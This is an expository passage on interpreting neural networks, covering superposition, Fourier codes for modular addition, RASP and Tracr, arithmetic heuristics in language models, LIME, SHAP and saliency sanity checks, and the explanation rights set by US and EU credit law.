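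Under the superposition hypothesis, a network's states encode more features than they have dimensions, where a feature is whatever structure in the activations corresponds to a concept. A space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another, so the features' directions can't all be at right angles. In a plane, for example, three directions can be 120 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −0.5 along the other two, so the feature is easy to identify. If two are present at that strength, the reading along each of their directions is only 0.5. This arrangement therefore works best when features seldom occur together.

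Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many directions, have recovered millions of features from shared activation spaces, many of them easier to interpret than single neurons. Neither point settles whether superposition occurs in large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and they cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

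Some codes don't fit the picture of one direction per concept. The best-understood example comes from modular addition, which is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face where 9 + 5 = 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains how a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to do it by placing the numbers on a circle. On a clock face each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 lies at 270 degrees and 5 at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network holds sines and cosines of the angles rather than the angles themselves, and combines them with formulas such as

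cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*.

It does this at several frequencies, using several circles that the numbers go around at different speeds. A single direction would not work as a code for the numbers, because 11 and 0 are neighbours on the clock but would lie at opposite ends of a line.

*Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a test of this account on models trained for modular addition and subtraction. The models could still do the task when the experimenters removed all variation from a layer's activations except five wave patterns (Fourier components), and they needed those components to perform well. The paper does not predict this Fourier code for finding the larger of two numbers, because the answer depends on the numbers' order, not on a sum that wraps around.

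We also cannot infer the code from the task alone. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on ordinary addition and found that circular codes emerged when the answer took up several tokens, which required the model to compute each output token as a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer was a single token, several strategies were possible, and the resulting code depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Two networks that give the same sums may therefore need explanations in different terms.

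This affects how we should interpret a failed search. If nobody finds a neuron that represents giving in GPT-2 small, a direction may still carry the information, and if no direction does, a more complicated code might. But a researcher who allows any code at all can claim to find almost anything, as a theorem about unrestricted alignment maps confirms.

### What an architecture can exclude

Sometimes we can rule out a term without searching the network for it, because no setting of the weights would let the network draw the distinction the term describes. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied such limits in 1969. Suppose two people apply for a loan together and a single unit decides. Let *x*₁ be 1 if the first applicant has a job and 0 if not, and let *x*₂ be the same for the second. The unit approves the loan if *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is greater than a threshold *t*.

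Someone might explain an approval by saying that exactly one applicant had a job. If that were the unit's criterion, the unit would have to approve when only the first applicant has a job, so *w*₁ > *t*, and when only the second does, so *w*₂ > *t*. It would also have to refuse when neither does, so *t* ≥ 0. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2*t* ≥ *t*, so the unit also approves when both have jobs. No choice of weights can therefore make "exactly one" its criterion. Adding a second layer removes this limit. For example, the network of Geiger and colleagues detects whether its inputs differ.

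In GPT-2 small, and in most language models since, the state at each word can depend only on that word and the words before it. This rules out some explanations of the mango sentence. For example, the model cannot have identified Kristi as the giver when it processed "Friends Juana and Kristi", because nothing up to that point indicates who will give the mango away, and the model could at best predict it. If a state marks Kristi as the giver, it must arise later in the sentence.

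A network's depth sets another limit. Each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has an attention step, which moves information between positions, and then an MLP step, which processes each position separately, so the network performs 24 steps in a row, however long the text is. Suppose a text describes 100 swaps among five cups, one of which hides a ball, and a model of this size names the right cup straight away. The model cannot have followed the ball through each swap in turn, because 24 steps are too few for 100 sequential swaps.

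A network might take a shortcut by combining neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on, which would handle 100 swaps in seven rounds. But a long enough list would need more rounds than the network can perform. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2022) proved that an idealised kind of transformer can compute only what a certain class of shallow circuits can. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits cannot track arbitrary rearrangements of five objects through lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer of this kind can track the cups through lists of every length in a single pass.

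The words "in a single pass" matter because a model that writes down where the ball is after each swap runs the whole network again for every token, and each run can use the text from earlier runs. The explanation "it followed each swap in turn" may well be true of such a model.

### Programs that a transformer could run

To show that a term is within a transformer's capacity, we can write a program that uses it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced a programming language for this purpose called RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing. A RASP program works on sequences of values, one for each position in the text. It has two kinds of instruction:

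- An elementwise operation changes each value separately, roughly as an MLP step does. Multiplying the positions 0, 1, 2 by three gives 0, 3, 6.
- A select-aggregate operation lets each position choose other positions by some test and take the average of what it finds there, roughly as an attention head does. If the first position selects only itself, the second selects nothing and the third selects the first two, the values 10, 20, 30 become 10, 0, 15.

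A RASP program also shows how many layers and heads are enough for the task. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) explains that short programs correspond to functions that transformers can easily represent. Failing to find a program is only weak evidence that a transformer can't do the task, because a better programmer might find one, and RASP may not capture everything a transformer can do.

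We can sketch programs along these lines for both explanations of "Juana":

| Step | Repetition | Giver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mark each name that has already appeared | Copy to each position the word just before it |
| 2 | At the last word, fetch the marked name (Kristi) | At the last word, fetch the word copied to "gave" (Kristi) |
| 3 | Copy a name other than Kristi (Juana) | Copy a name other than Kristi (Juana) |

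Each program moves information between positions three times, which 12 layers could easily accommodate. So the architecture does not decide between the two explanations.

The second program finds the word before "gave", which is usually the giver in simple sentences. Given "The woman who had found the mango gave it to", it would fetch "mango", so "giver" also overstates what the program represents. If a network worked this way, it would be more accurate to say "it took Kristi to be the name before 'gave'".

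*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. The compiler first lists the program's operations and the values each variable can take. It then translates every operation into an attention or MLP block, arranges the blocks in layers and writes out the weights. Each variable gets directions that nothing else uses. One example program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter "x". Of the compiled network's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input, one records whether the current token is an "x", and one holds the fraction. We know these terms fit the network because the compiler put them there, so researchers can check whether their methods find them.

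Lindner and colleagues also compressed their networks by training a projection into fewer dimensions. The "x" counter could do its task in six dimensions instead of 14. An eight-dimensional version discarded inputs it didn't need and stored some of the remaining variables in overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

After compression, a network that sorts numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched those of the original. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of outputs was about 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. The original had a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list, while the compressed network seemed to store the place as a single number. Both networks can therefore be described as computing where each number belongs, but only the original can be described as switching on a unit for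 third place.

Networks that learn from examples can differ more from a RASP program. *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) recounts a comparison of trained transformers with programs for the same tasks, in which the attention patterns for reversing a string matched only partly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) reports that compiled networks often have more layers than they need and use far more dimensions than trained ones. Showing that a network could represent a program therefore does not show that a trained network implements it.

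### Arithmetic by many partial rules

A network's method for addition can be far from the one people would name. If a language model completes "226 + 68 =" with "294", people would naturally say it applied the addition rule. Small transformers can learn an exact method for modular addition, so the architecture does not make this explanation implausible. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four general-purpose language models with roughly 6 to 70 billion weights produce such answers.

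They concentrated on Llama3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, and found which parts affect its answers by patching in activations from other sums. Most of the computation took place in the MLP steps of the middle and later layers, where about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for correct answers. Many of these neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. One, for example, was active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. It helps with "226 − 68 =", whose answer is 158, but it can't single out 158. If another neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 are raised by both. With enough neurons of this sort, the correct answer gets the highest score.

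Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types, such as those that respond to a range of results or to an even first number, and then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that fitted the type fell from 95% by an average of 29%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. Switching off neurons from several types that fitted a particular sum lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from types that didn't. The sums the model got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, but those neurons gave the correct answer less total support.

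Other researchers think models add in a more algorithmic way. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sets out the evidence on both sides, including a proposal by Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) that medium-sized language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a version of the clock method. Nikankin and colleagues accept that such wave-like features exist but regard them as part of a larger mechanism. They also admit that people defined their heuristic types, and that their models read numbers of up to three digits as single tokens. Models that read one digit at a time or write out their working might add differently.

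For the prompt "226 + 68 =", "the model added the numbers" is fine as a description of the result. "It applied the addition rule" is a claim about how the model got there, and for Llama3-8B the evidence is against it if the rule is the one children learn, with columns and carrying. "It combined many clues about the size and form of the answer" is less elegant, but it fits the experiments better and helps explain why the model fails on some sums that are no harder than the ones it gets right.

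### Scoring propositions that the interpreter chose

Nikankin and colleagues had to decide which patterns to look for. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) offers a more general method, which can score any neuron against any proposition. The method starts from a finite set of situations the network might encounter, such as 1,024 images with their correct labels. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. The method treats a neuron's activation in each situation as the degree to which the neuron favours that situation.

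To turn activations into a score, suppose that someone begins with a probability for each situation. She multiplies each one by *e* raised to the power of the activation, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The neuron speaks for a proposition *A* with strength

*D* = ½ log (odds of *A* afterwards / odds of *A* beforehand),

where the odds of *A* are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, and the logarithm is the natural one. Here is the calculation for four equally likely situations:

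| Situation | Activation | *e* to that power | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.26 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The proposition that is true in situations 1 and 2 had odds of 1 beforehand. Its odds afterwards are (7.39 + 2.72) / (0.37 + 0.14), which is *e*³ (about 20) if the inputs aren't rounded. The logarithm of *e*³ is 3, so *D* is 1.5. For the proposition that is true in situations 1 and 3, the odds rise from 1 to *e*, or about 2.7, so *D* is 0.5. The neuron therefore also provides evidence for this proposition, even though nothing connects the two situations except our choice to group them.

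The method did well in experiments on LeNet, a classic image network that Hornischer and Leitgeb trained to recognise handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy. For each digit, they used images of it to find the 20 neurons, in a hidden layer of 128, that counted most strongly against it. They replaced each of these neurons' activations *a* with *m* − 3*a*, where *m* was the neuron's average. For example, a neuron with an average of −1 and a current activation of −2 would change from −2 to 5. For every digit except 1, the network then changed its answer on every image.

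It was harder to make the network identify a particular digit that wasn't there. They changed the 20 neurons that most strongly supported the digit, this time to *m* − 5*a*, and succeeded about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits. In a small language model, Hornischer and Leitgeb changed five neurons that supported classifying a film review as positive and five that counted against it. This turned correct "positive" answers into "negative" ones in 97.9% of cases.

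These results are good evidence that the high-scoring neurons affect the output, but weaker evidence about what the neurons represent, partly because large changes such as *m* − 5*a* may put the network into states that no real input would produce.

Under the formula, the score for "not *A*" is always the score for *A* with the sign reversed. It follows, though Hornischer and Leitgeb do not say so, that any given neuron gives a positive score to half of all possible propositions, leaving aside scores of exactly zero. With 1,024 situations there are more than 10³⁰⁰ propositions, and nearly all of them are arbitrary groupings of situations that no one would think of naming. The interpreter picks "the image shows a 3" from among them, so a positive score for it does not show that the network could represent that proposition.

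The problem is worse with the mango sentences. If the situations are all standard sentences, "Kristi is the giver" and "Kristi's name occurs twice" are true in exactly the same situations, so the method defines them as one proposition and they get the same score for every neuron. Whether an interpreter reports that a neuron indicates that Kristi is the giver or that her name occurs twice will then depend on whether the interpreter thinks in terms of giving or repetition.

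The two propositions can get different scores once the set of situations includes enough sentences like the one in which Rosa gives the mango to Dana or Ella. A score is therefore more informative if the interpreter included situations in which rival propositions differ, and if she compares her chosen proposition with others that she did not expect to score well.

### Concepts that have no human word

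Some human words may match no state in the network, and the network may also have states that no human word matches. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct unit of information that is reusable across contexts, without requiring that people be able to name it. They also say that most interpretability research deals with concepts people already understand. An explanation in familiar words may therefore leave out what mattered most, or describe it imprecisely with the nearest available word.

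Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using Our Existing Vocabulary* that people should coin new words for machine concepts they need to learn and for human concepts they want to teach machines. A good new word would be general enough to use in many contexts but precise enough to be informative. They added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that encode those words. One word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied. The experiment shows that a new word can get a model to do something specific, but not that people can learn an unfamiliar concept from a machine, because people already had words for length and variety.

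Schut and colleagues (2025) tried that with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself instead of studying human games. They looked for directions in its activations that distinguished the lines of play AlphaZero chose from worse ones. They kept a direction only if examples of it could teach another network to choose AlphaZero's moves, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. They meant the second test to remove concepts that chess players already had.

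Four leading grandmasters then took part in a study in which they solved puzzles that exemplified the concepts, saw the moves AlphaZero would have made, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the second set of puzzles, though they had learned only from positions and moves, without definitions of the concepts.

The study had only four players, so practice or easier puzzles could explain some of the improvement. The players could also have found AlphaZero's moves more often without forming its concept, just as a network can avoid naming the giver without representing giving. Still, the study suggests that people can learn a concept they have no word for.

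If an explanation of one of AlphaZero's moves uses a word coined for one of the system's concepts, readers who haven't learned the word won't understand the explanation. It needs to include example positions, some with the concept and some without, so that readers can learn to apply the word. It also needs to identify the direction in the activations that the word stands for, so that experimenters can test whether the move depended on that direction.

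## Testing explanations that name parts of the input

Some explanations mention only the input, so they don't need terms for a network's internal states. When a lender tells an applicant "Your income and debts led to the refusal", it claims that its network's output depended on those parts of the input, which researchers call input features. It claims nothing about how the network represents creditworthiness. A feature attribution method scores each input feature by its share in the output. LIME, SHAP and gradient saliency are the best-known methods, and they can produce different lists of important features for the same output.

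### How the lists are made

LIME imitates the model in the neighbourhood of one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe how it explains the label that a classifier gave to a text:

1. Make many copies of the text, perhaps 5,000, with randomly chosen words removed.
2. Run the classifier on every copy and record its outputs.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
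4. Fit a linear model to the outputs, in which each word adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and allow it only a few words.

The linear model is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for a complicated one, and the few words it uses are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that sorted messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training texts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier relied on accidental patterns like this in the training texts, which nobody would have learned from its accuracy alone.

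The list depends on how the user divides up the input. Ribeiro and colleagues represent a text only by which words occur in it, so removing "Kristi" from the mango sentence removes both occurrences, and LIME cannot show that the second one in particular matters. To test that, the user has to treat each position in the text as a separate feature. Some choices of feature can't express the right answer. For example, no list of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro".

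SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the input features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output and its average output. Suppose that a lender's model gives the average applicant 20 points. It gives 40 on average if we know only this applicant's income, 30 if we know only her payment history, and 80 if we know both. If we add income first, it contributes 20 points and payment history contributes 40. If we add payment history first, it contributes 10 and income contributes 50. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, 35 for income and 25 for payment history, and they add up to the 60 points by which she beats the average. With *M* features, the value for feature *i* is

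*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* of other features, |*S*| is the number of features in the set, and *f*(*S*) is the expected output when we know only those features.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from features, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the output, missing features must get zero, and a feature's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that adding the feature raises the output by at least as much as before, whichever other features are present. The proof determines which method to use if one wants those conditions, but it doesn't show that they are the right ones for a loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would get her the loan.

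Calculating *f*(*S*) is difficult because most models can't run with gaps in the input. One solution is to average the model's output over people who share the known values. But suppose the model uses income but not the number of cars someone owns. People with several cars tend to have higher incomes, so knowing that someone owns several raises the expected output, and the number of cars gets credit even though the model doesn't use it. The common shortcut is to treat the features as independent and fill the gaps with values from anyone in the data. The number of cars then gets no credit, but the model may have to score unrealistic inputs, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

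Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes when each number in the input changes slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) gives a linear function, *f* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, as the simplest case. Its gradient is the pair of weights (*w*₁, *w*₂). For an image, the gradient has a number for every pixel, and a picture of those numbers is a saliency map.

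A gradient can be zero for a feature that made a large difference. Suppose an applicant's score rises by one point for every thousand dollars of income, up to 50 points, and then stays flat. If her income is $80,000, a small change in it doesn't affect her score, so the gradient is zero. Integrated Gradients, a related method, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as zero income, to the actual input, and multiplies the average by the distance. Here the average is 50/80 of a point per thousand dollars, and multiplying it by 80 attributes all 50 points to income. Both results are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of small changes from her current income, while Integrated Gradients compares her with someone who has no income.

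### Deletion and retraining

The erasure test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe for highlighted words also works for other input features. Researchers often delete more and more of the top features and plot how quickly the model's accuracy falls. They also run the test in reverse, starting from a blank input and adding the top features first. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) applies both versions to concepts inside an image network and treats a steep fall in accuracy after deletion as a sign of faithfulness.

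Deletion creates inputs unlike any in training. A network trained on whole photographs may never have been given one with a grey square in it, so its accuracy might fall because the square is unfamiliar and not because the missing patch was important. In the mango sentence, deleting the second "Kristi" leaves "gave it to" without a subject. If the model then stops favouring "Juana", we can't tell whether the missing name or the broken grammar caused the change. Replacing the name with "Rosa" avoids this problem because the sentence stays grammatical. Deleting the same number of features at random is a useful control, though a grey square and scattered grey pixels may differ from the training images in different ways.

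The test also favours some methods over others. LIME builds its list for an image by greying out patches, so it has an advantage if the experimenter greys out patches too.

Removing features from an input can confuse a network that never saw such gaps in training, and retraining is meant to prevent this. The experimenter removes the features ranked most important from all the training data, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how much less accurate it is than the original. Sara Hooker and colleagues ran this test on image networks in 2019 and found that many popular attribution methods picked out important pixels no better than random choice.

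But retraining changes the network that we wanted to explain. Imagine that a lender's records contain both annual and monthly income, and that the original network uses only the annual figure. A new network trained without the annual figure will learn to use the monthly one and be just as accurate. We would conclude from the test that annual income didn't matter, even though the original network's output depended on it completely. Retraining measures how much information the removed features add to the rest of the data. Lundberg and Lee describe an older way of calculating Shapley values that retrains the model for every subset of features, and it has the same fault. It also takes a lot of computation, since even ten features require 1,024 models.

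### Randomising the model

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps without needing to know which features matter. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so a map that hardly changes can't depend much on that learning.

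When the weights were randomised, the maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the gradient back, stayed almost the same even when all the weights were random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes in a picture without using a network. An outline of a bird seems to a viewer like a good explanation of the label "bird".

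Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers, a person could still make out the bird in the map, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their scores was still similar. When the ranking also took account of whether scores were positive or negative, its correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomization began. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so some of what the viewer sees is the photograph itself.

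A second test used networks trained on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images with more than 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new ones. If an explanation method produces similar maps for such a network and for one trained on the correct labels, it isn't explaining the link between images and labels.

Later work showed that the verdicts depend partly on how the test is run. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave gradients unmodified did respond to random weights, though the results depended on how the experimenters randomised the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the images. On pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, both plain gradients and guided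 backpropagation passed. A photograph of a single bird may give any method little to highlight except the bird, whatever the weights are. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) still described guided backpropagation as independent of the model's weights, which oversimplifies these results.

Passing is easier to misread than failing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the test on a new image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. That doesn't follow. A program that scrambled the weights and printed them as a picture would pass as well. The test can show that a map ignores the model, and for that purpose it is cheap and worth running. (Researchers also use networks with random weights as a baseline for methods that look at internal states.)

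### What attribution scores can't reveal

Most people who are given a list of features want to know what would happen if one of them changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) mention researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. The paper proves that such inferences can fail to beat guessing.

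The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. It is linear if, when features contribute separately to the output, each gets the score it would get alone.

A model with one feature is enough to show the idea behind the proof. Completeness then requires the feature's attribution to equal the output at the actual input minus the output at the baseline, whatever the model does in between. Suppose the baseline is no income, and two models both give 0 points for no income and 50 points for an income of $80,000. The first model's output rises steadily with income, while the second's rises to 60 points at $70,000 and then falls. Income gets an attribution of 50 in both, but an applicant who earns $80,000 would score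 higher by earning more under the first model and by earning less under the second. Two models can also be identical for everyone who earns about $80,000 and still produce different attributions, because they differ at the baseline.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result in terms of a user who looks only at the attribution and has to decide which of two kinds of model she is dealing with, for example one where raising a feature raises the output or one where it lowers it. Call her chance of being right about the first kind, in the worst case, her specificity, and her chance of being right about the second kind, again in the worst case, her sensitivity. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each. The theorem says that no rule for reading the attributions can do better than

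specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

It assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, and that the model could be any member of a large family that includes piecewise linear functions. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption. The methods do work for linear models, which don't meet it.

The networks that people actually train may be better behaved than a worst-case theorem suggests, so Bilodeau and colleagues tested explanation methods on five sets of tabular data, such as credit applications, and three sets of images. They trained ten networks on each set and used the methods to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output more than decreasing it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better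 on the tabular data, as one would expect, since both questions were about small changes. On images, every method was close to chance. This may be partly because each image feature was a single pixel, and few people care about one pixel.

Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again, for example with a higher income to find out whether that would help. This can take many runs when the question covers combinations of features. In one of their examples, a test for whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark needs roughly 20,000 runs to detect more than 90% of the models that do, with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. For the mango sentence, one run with the second "Kristi" changed to "Juana" answers the question most readers would have.

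### A close match to the network

A surrogate such as LIME's is at least open to a direct check, because we can compare its outputs with the network's. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, examined what a good result on this check means. He used a single linear surrogate *g* for all of a network's outputs *f*, instead of a new one for each input, and scored it by

*λ* = 1 − (average of (*f* − *g*)²) / (variance of *f*).

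A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0 means the surrogate does no better than always giving the network's average output.

For a network that predicted medical insurance costs, the surrogate scored 0.9186. Eshbaugh then used the same kind of score to compare three models with the real costs:

| Model | Match with the real costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the real costs | 0.78 |
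| Linear surrogate trained to imitate the network | 0.67 |

It is not very surprising that the surrogate came last, because the linear model trained on the real costs is by construction the best linear fit to them on its training data, and no other linear model can beat it there. The size of the gap is more interesting, because the surrogate reproduced nearly all of the variation in the network's outputs and still missed whatever made the network better than an ordinary linear model.

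In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, Eshbaugh trained the models on middle-income areas. The surrogate matched the network about equally well in those areas and in the richest tenth of areas, with scores of about 0.65. But its price predictions were clearly worse than the network's in the middle-income areas and somewhat better in the richest tenth, where the network predicted prices poorly.

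The surrogate can still be a good description of the network. If a network is wrong about expensive houses, a faithful surrogate should be wrong about them too. A high score is evidence of behavioural faithfulness, on average, over the data used for the check. It does not show that the surrogate's weights describe what drives insurance costs, or that the network computes a weighted sum. It is also weak evidence about how well the surrogate matches the network for any one person, since the 8% of variation that the surrogate missed may be concentrated in unusual cases, and the people in those cases are often the ones asking for an explanation.

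### Rationalisation or idealisation

Babic and Cohen (2023) argue in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* that LIME and SHAP produce rationalisations, which fit a decision after the fact without giving the actual reasons for it. They compare the methods to a court clerk who has to tell a prisoner why a judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's cases and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. He tells the prisoner that he was refused because he lacked one, though he could equally have noticed that they all wore blue T-shirts and given that as the reason.

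Their other example is a law school that uses a network to admit students based on grades and an admission test. The network's boundary between admission and rejection is a curve, which a straight-line surrogate follows closely for test scores around 165. A student with a score of 175 who relied on that line would think she needed a grade average of about 3.0, but she would actually need about 3.4. Fitting a separate line for her wouldn't satisfy Babic and Cohen, because two applicants could then compare their explanations and find they had been told different rules.

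One reply, from the philosophy of science, is that scientists explain things with models they know to be false in some respects. The ideal gas law treats the molecules of a gas as if they didn't interact, but people still learn from it how pressure, volume and temperature are related. They also learn that the interactions make little difference under ordinary conditions, which is why the law can ignore them. Similarly, a LIME surrogate sets the influence of most words to zero, which is rarely quite true of the network but helps the reader see which words made a noticeable difference. On this view, a surrogate can explain the network's output even though it computes that output differently.

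The reply convincingly answers the claim that surrogates can only rationalise, and it helps answer the complaint about different rules. A curve has different slopes in different places, so two local lines can both be right, as long as each applicant learns where hers holds. The student with a score of 175 was misled because someone gave her a line that holds only near 165. But physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, while users of LIME often don't know when a surrogate fails. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that one can estimate the surrogate's error on the altered inputs and show it to the user. An explanation without that estimate is much harder to defend as an idealisation.

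The comparison with the clerk also leaves out that LIME runs the model on altered inputs, whereas the clerk only looked at past cases. To do the same, the clerk would have to ask the judge to decide the same case again with the diploma added, and then again with a different T-shirt. If the T-shirt made no difference, the clerk would know to drop it from the explanation. The comparison fits a surrogate fitted only to past decisions far better than it fits LIME.

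Even given the reply, a list of input features doesn't describe the network's steps, just as the success of the gas law doesn't show that real molecules pass through each other.

### Reasons that lenders must give

When a lender refuses someone credit, both US and European law require more than a plausible explanation. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles the applicant to the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. According to its official commentary, those reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

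This standard for naming input features is demanding. SHAP can fail it if the lender fills gaps in the input by averaging over similar people, because the number of cars may then appear in the refusal letter although the model ignored it. Under the commentary, a lender with a simple points system can use an easier method and name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant. Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, *w*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − average *x*ᵢ), so the two methods pick the same factors. This is not guaranteed for a neural network. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, told lenders in a circular that an algorithm's complexity is no excuse, and that they must be able to check the accuracy of any after-the-fact approximation.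 The regulation and its commentary are safer to rely on than a circular, which the Bureau can withdraw at any time, as it did with dozens of guidance documents in May 2025.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. Babic and Cohen recount that scholars disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice settled much of this disagreement in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result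 might be enough.

Following that suggestion means explaining how different data would have changed the decision, which Bilodeau and colleagues showed that SHAP scores can't reliably do. A company can find this out by running its model again with the data changed, and an applicant with access to the model could check the answer the same way. The American rule requires less, because a lender can name the right factors without saying what would have changed the decision.

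Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for a clear explanation when a company or public body uses certain high-risk AI systems to help make a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right depends on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which start to apply later than the Act itself. When an official makes the final decision, a list of the features that drove the model's score covers only part of what Article 86 requires. If the official overrode the score or never looked at it, the list may be faithful to the model and still give the wrong reasons for the decision.

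## Checking that the system represents what the reason mentions

Finding activations that differ between sentences where Kristi gives and sentences where Juana gives isn't enough to show that a network has the state the giver explanation requires. Activations differ whenever the text differs, and the difference may come from word order, repeated names or something nobody has thought of.

### Information, use and error

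Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes a test for each of three criteria for a representation: it carries information, the system uses it in its task, and it can be in error. She takes these criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science and treats them as building blocks for a theory of representation rather than as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

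Activations carry information about a property if knowing them reduces our uncertainty about it:

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

Here *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property *Z* before we look at the activations *h*, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the giver is the first-named friend in half of our sentences and the second-named in the other half, so *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is hard to measure directly. But we can train a classifier to identify the giver from the activations and calculate its average loss, which is high when it gives the right answer a low probability. Sampling error aside, the loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If the loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the giver.

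This criterion is easy to meet because the sentence itself contains the information. Any layer that preserves the words and their order will also contain it, whether or not the network uses it.

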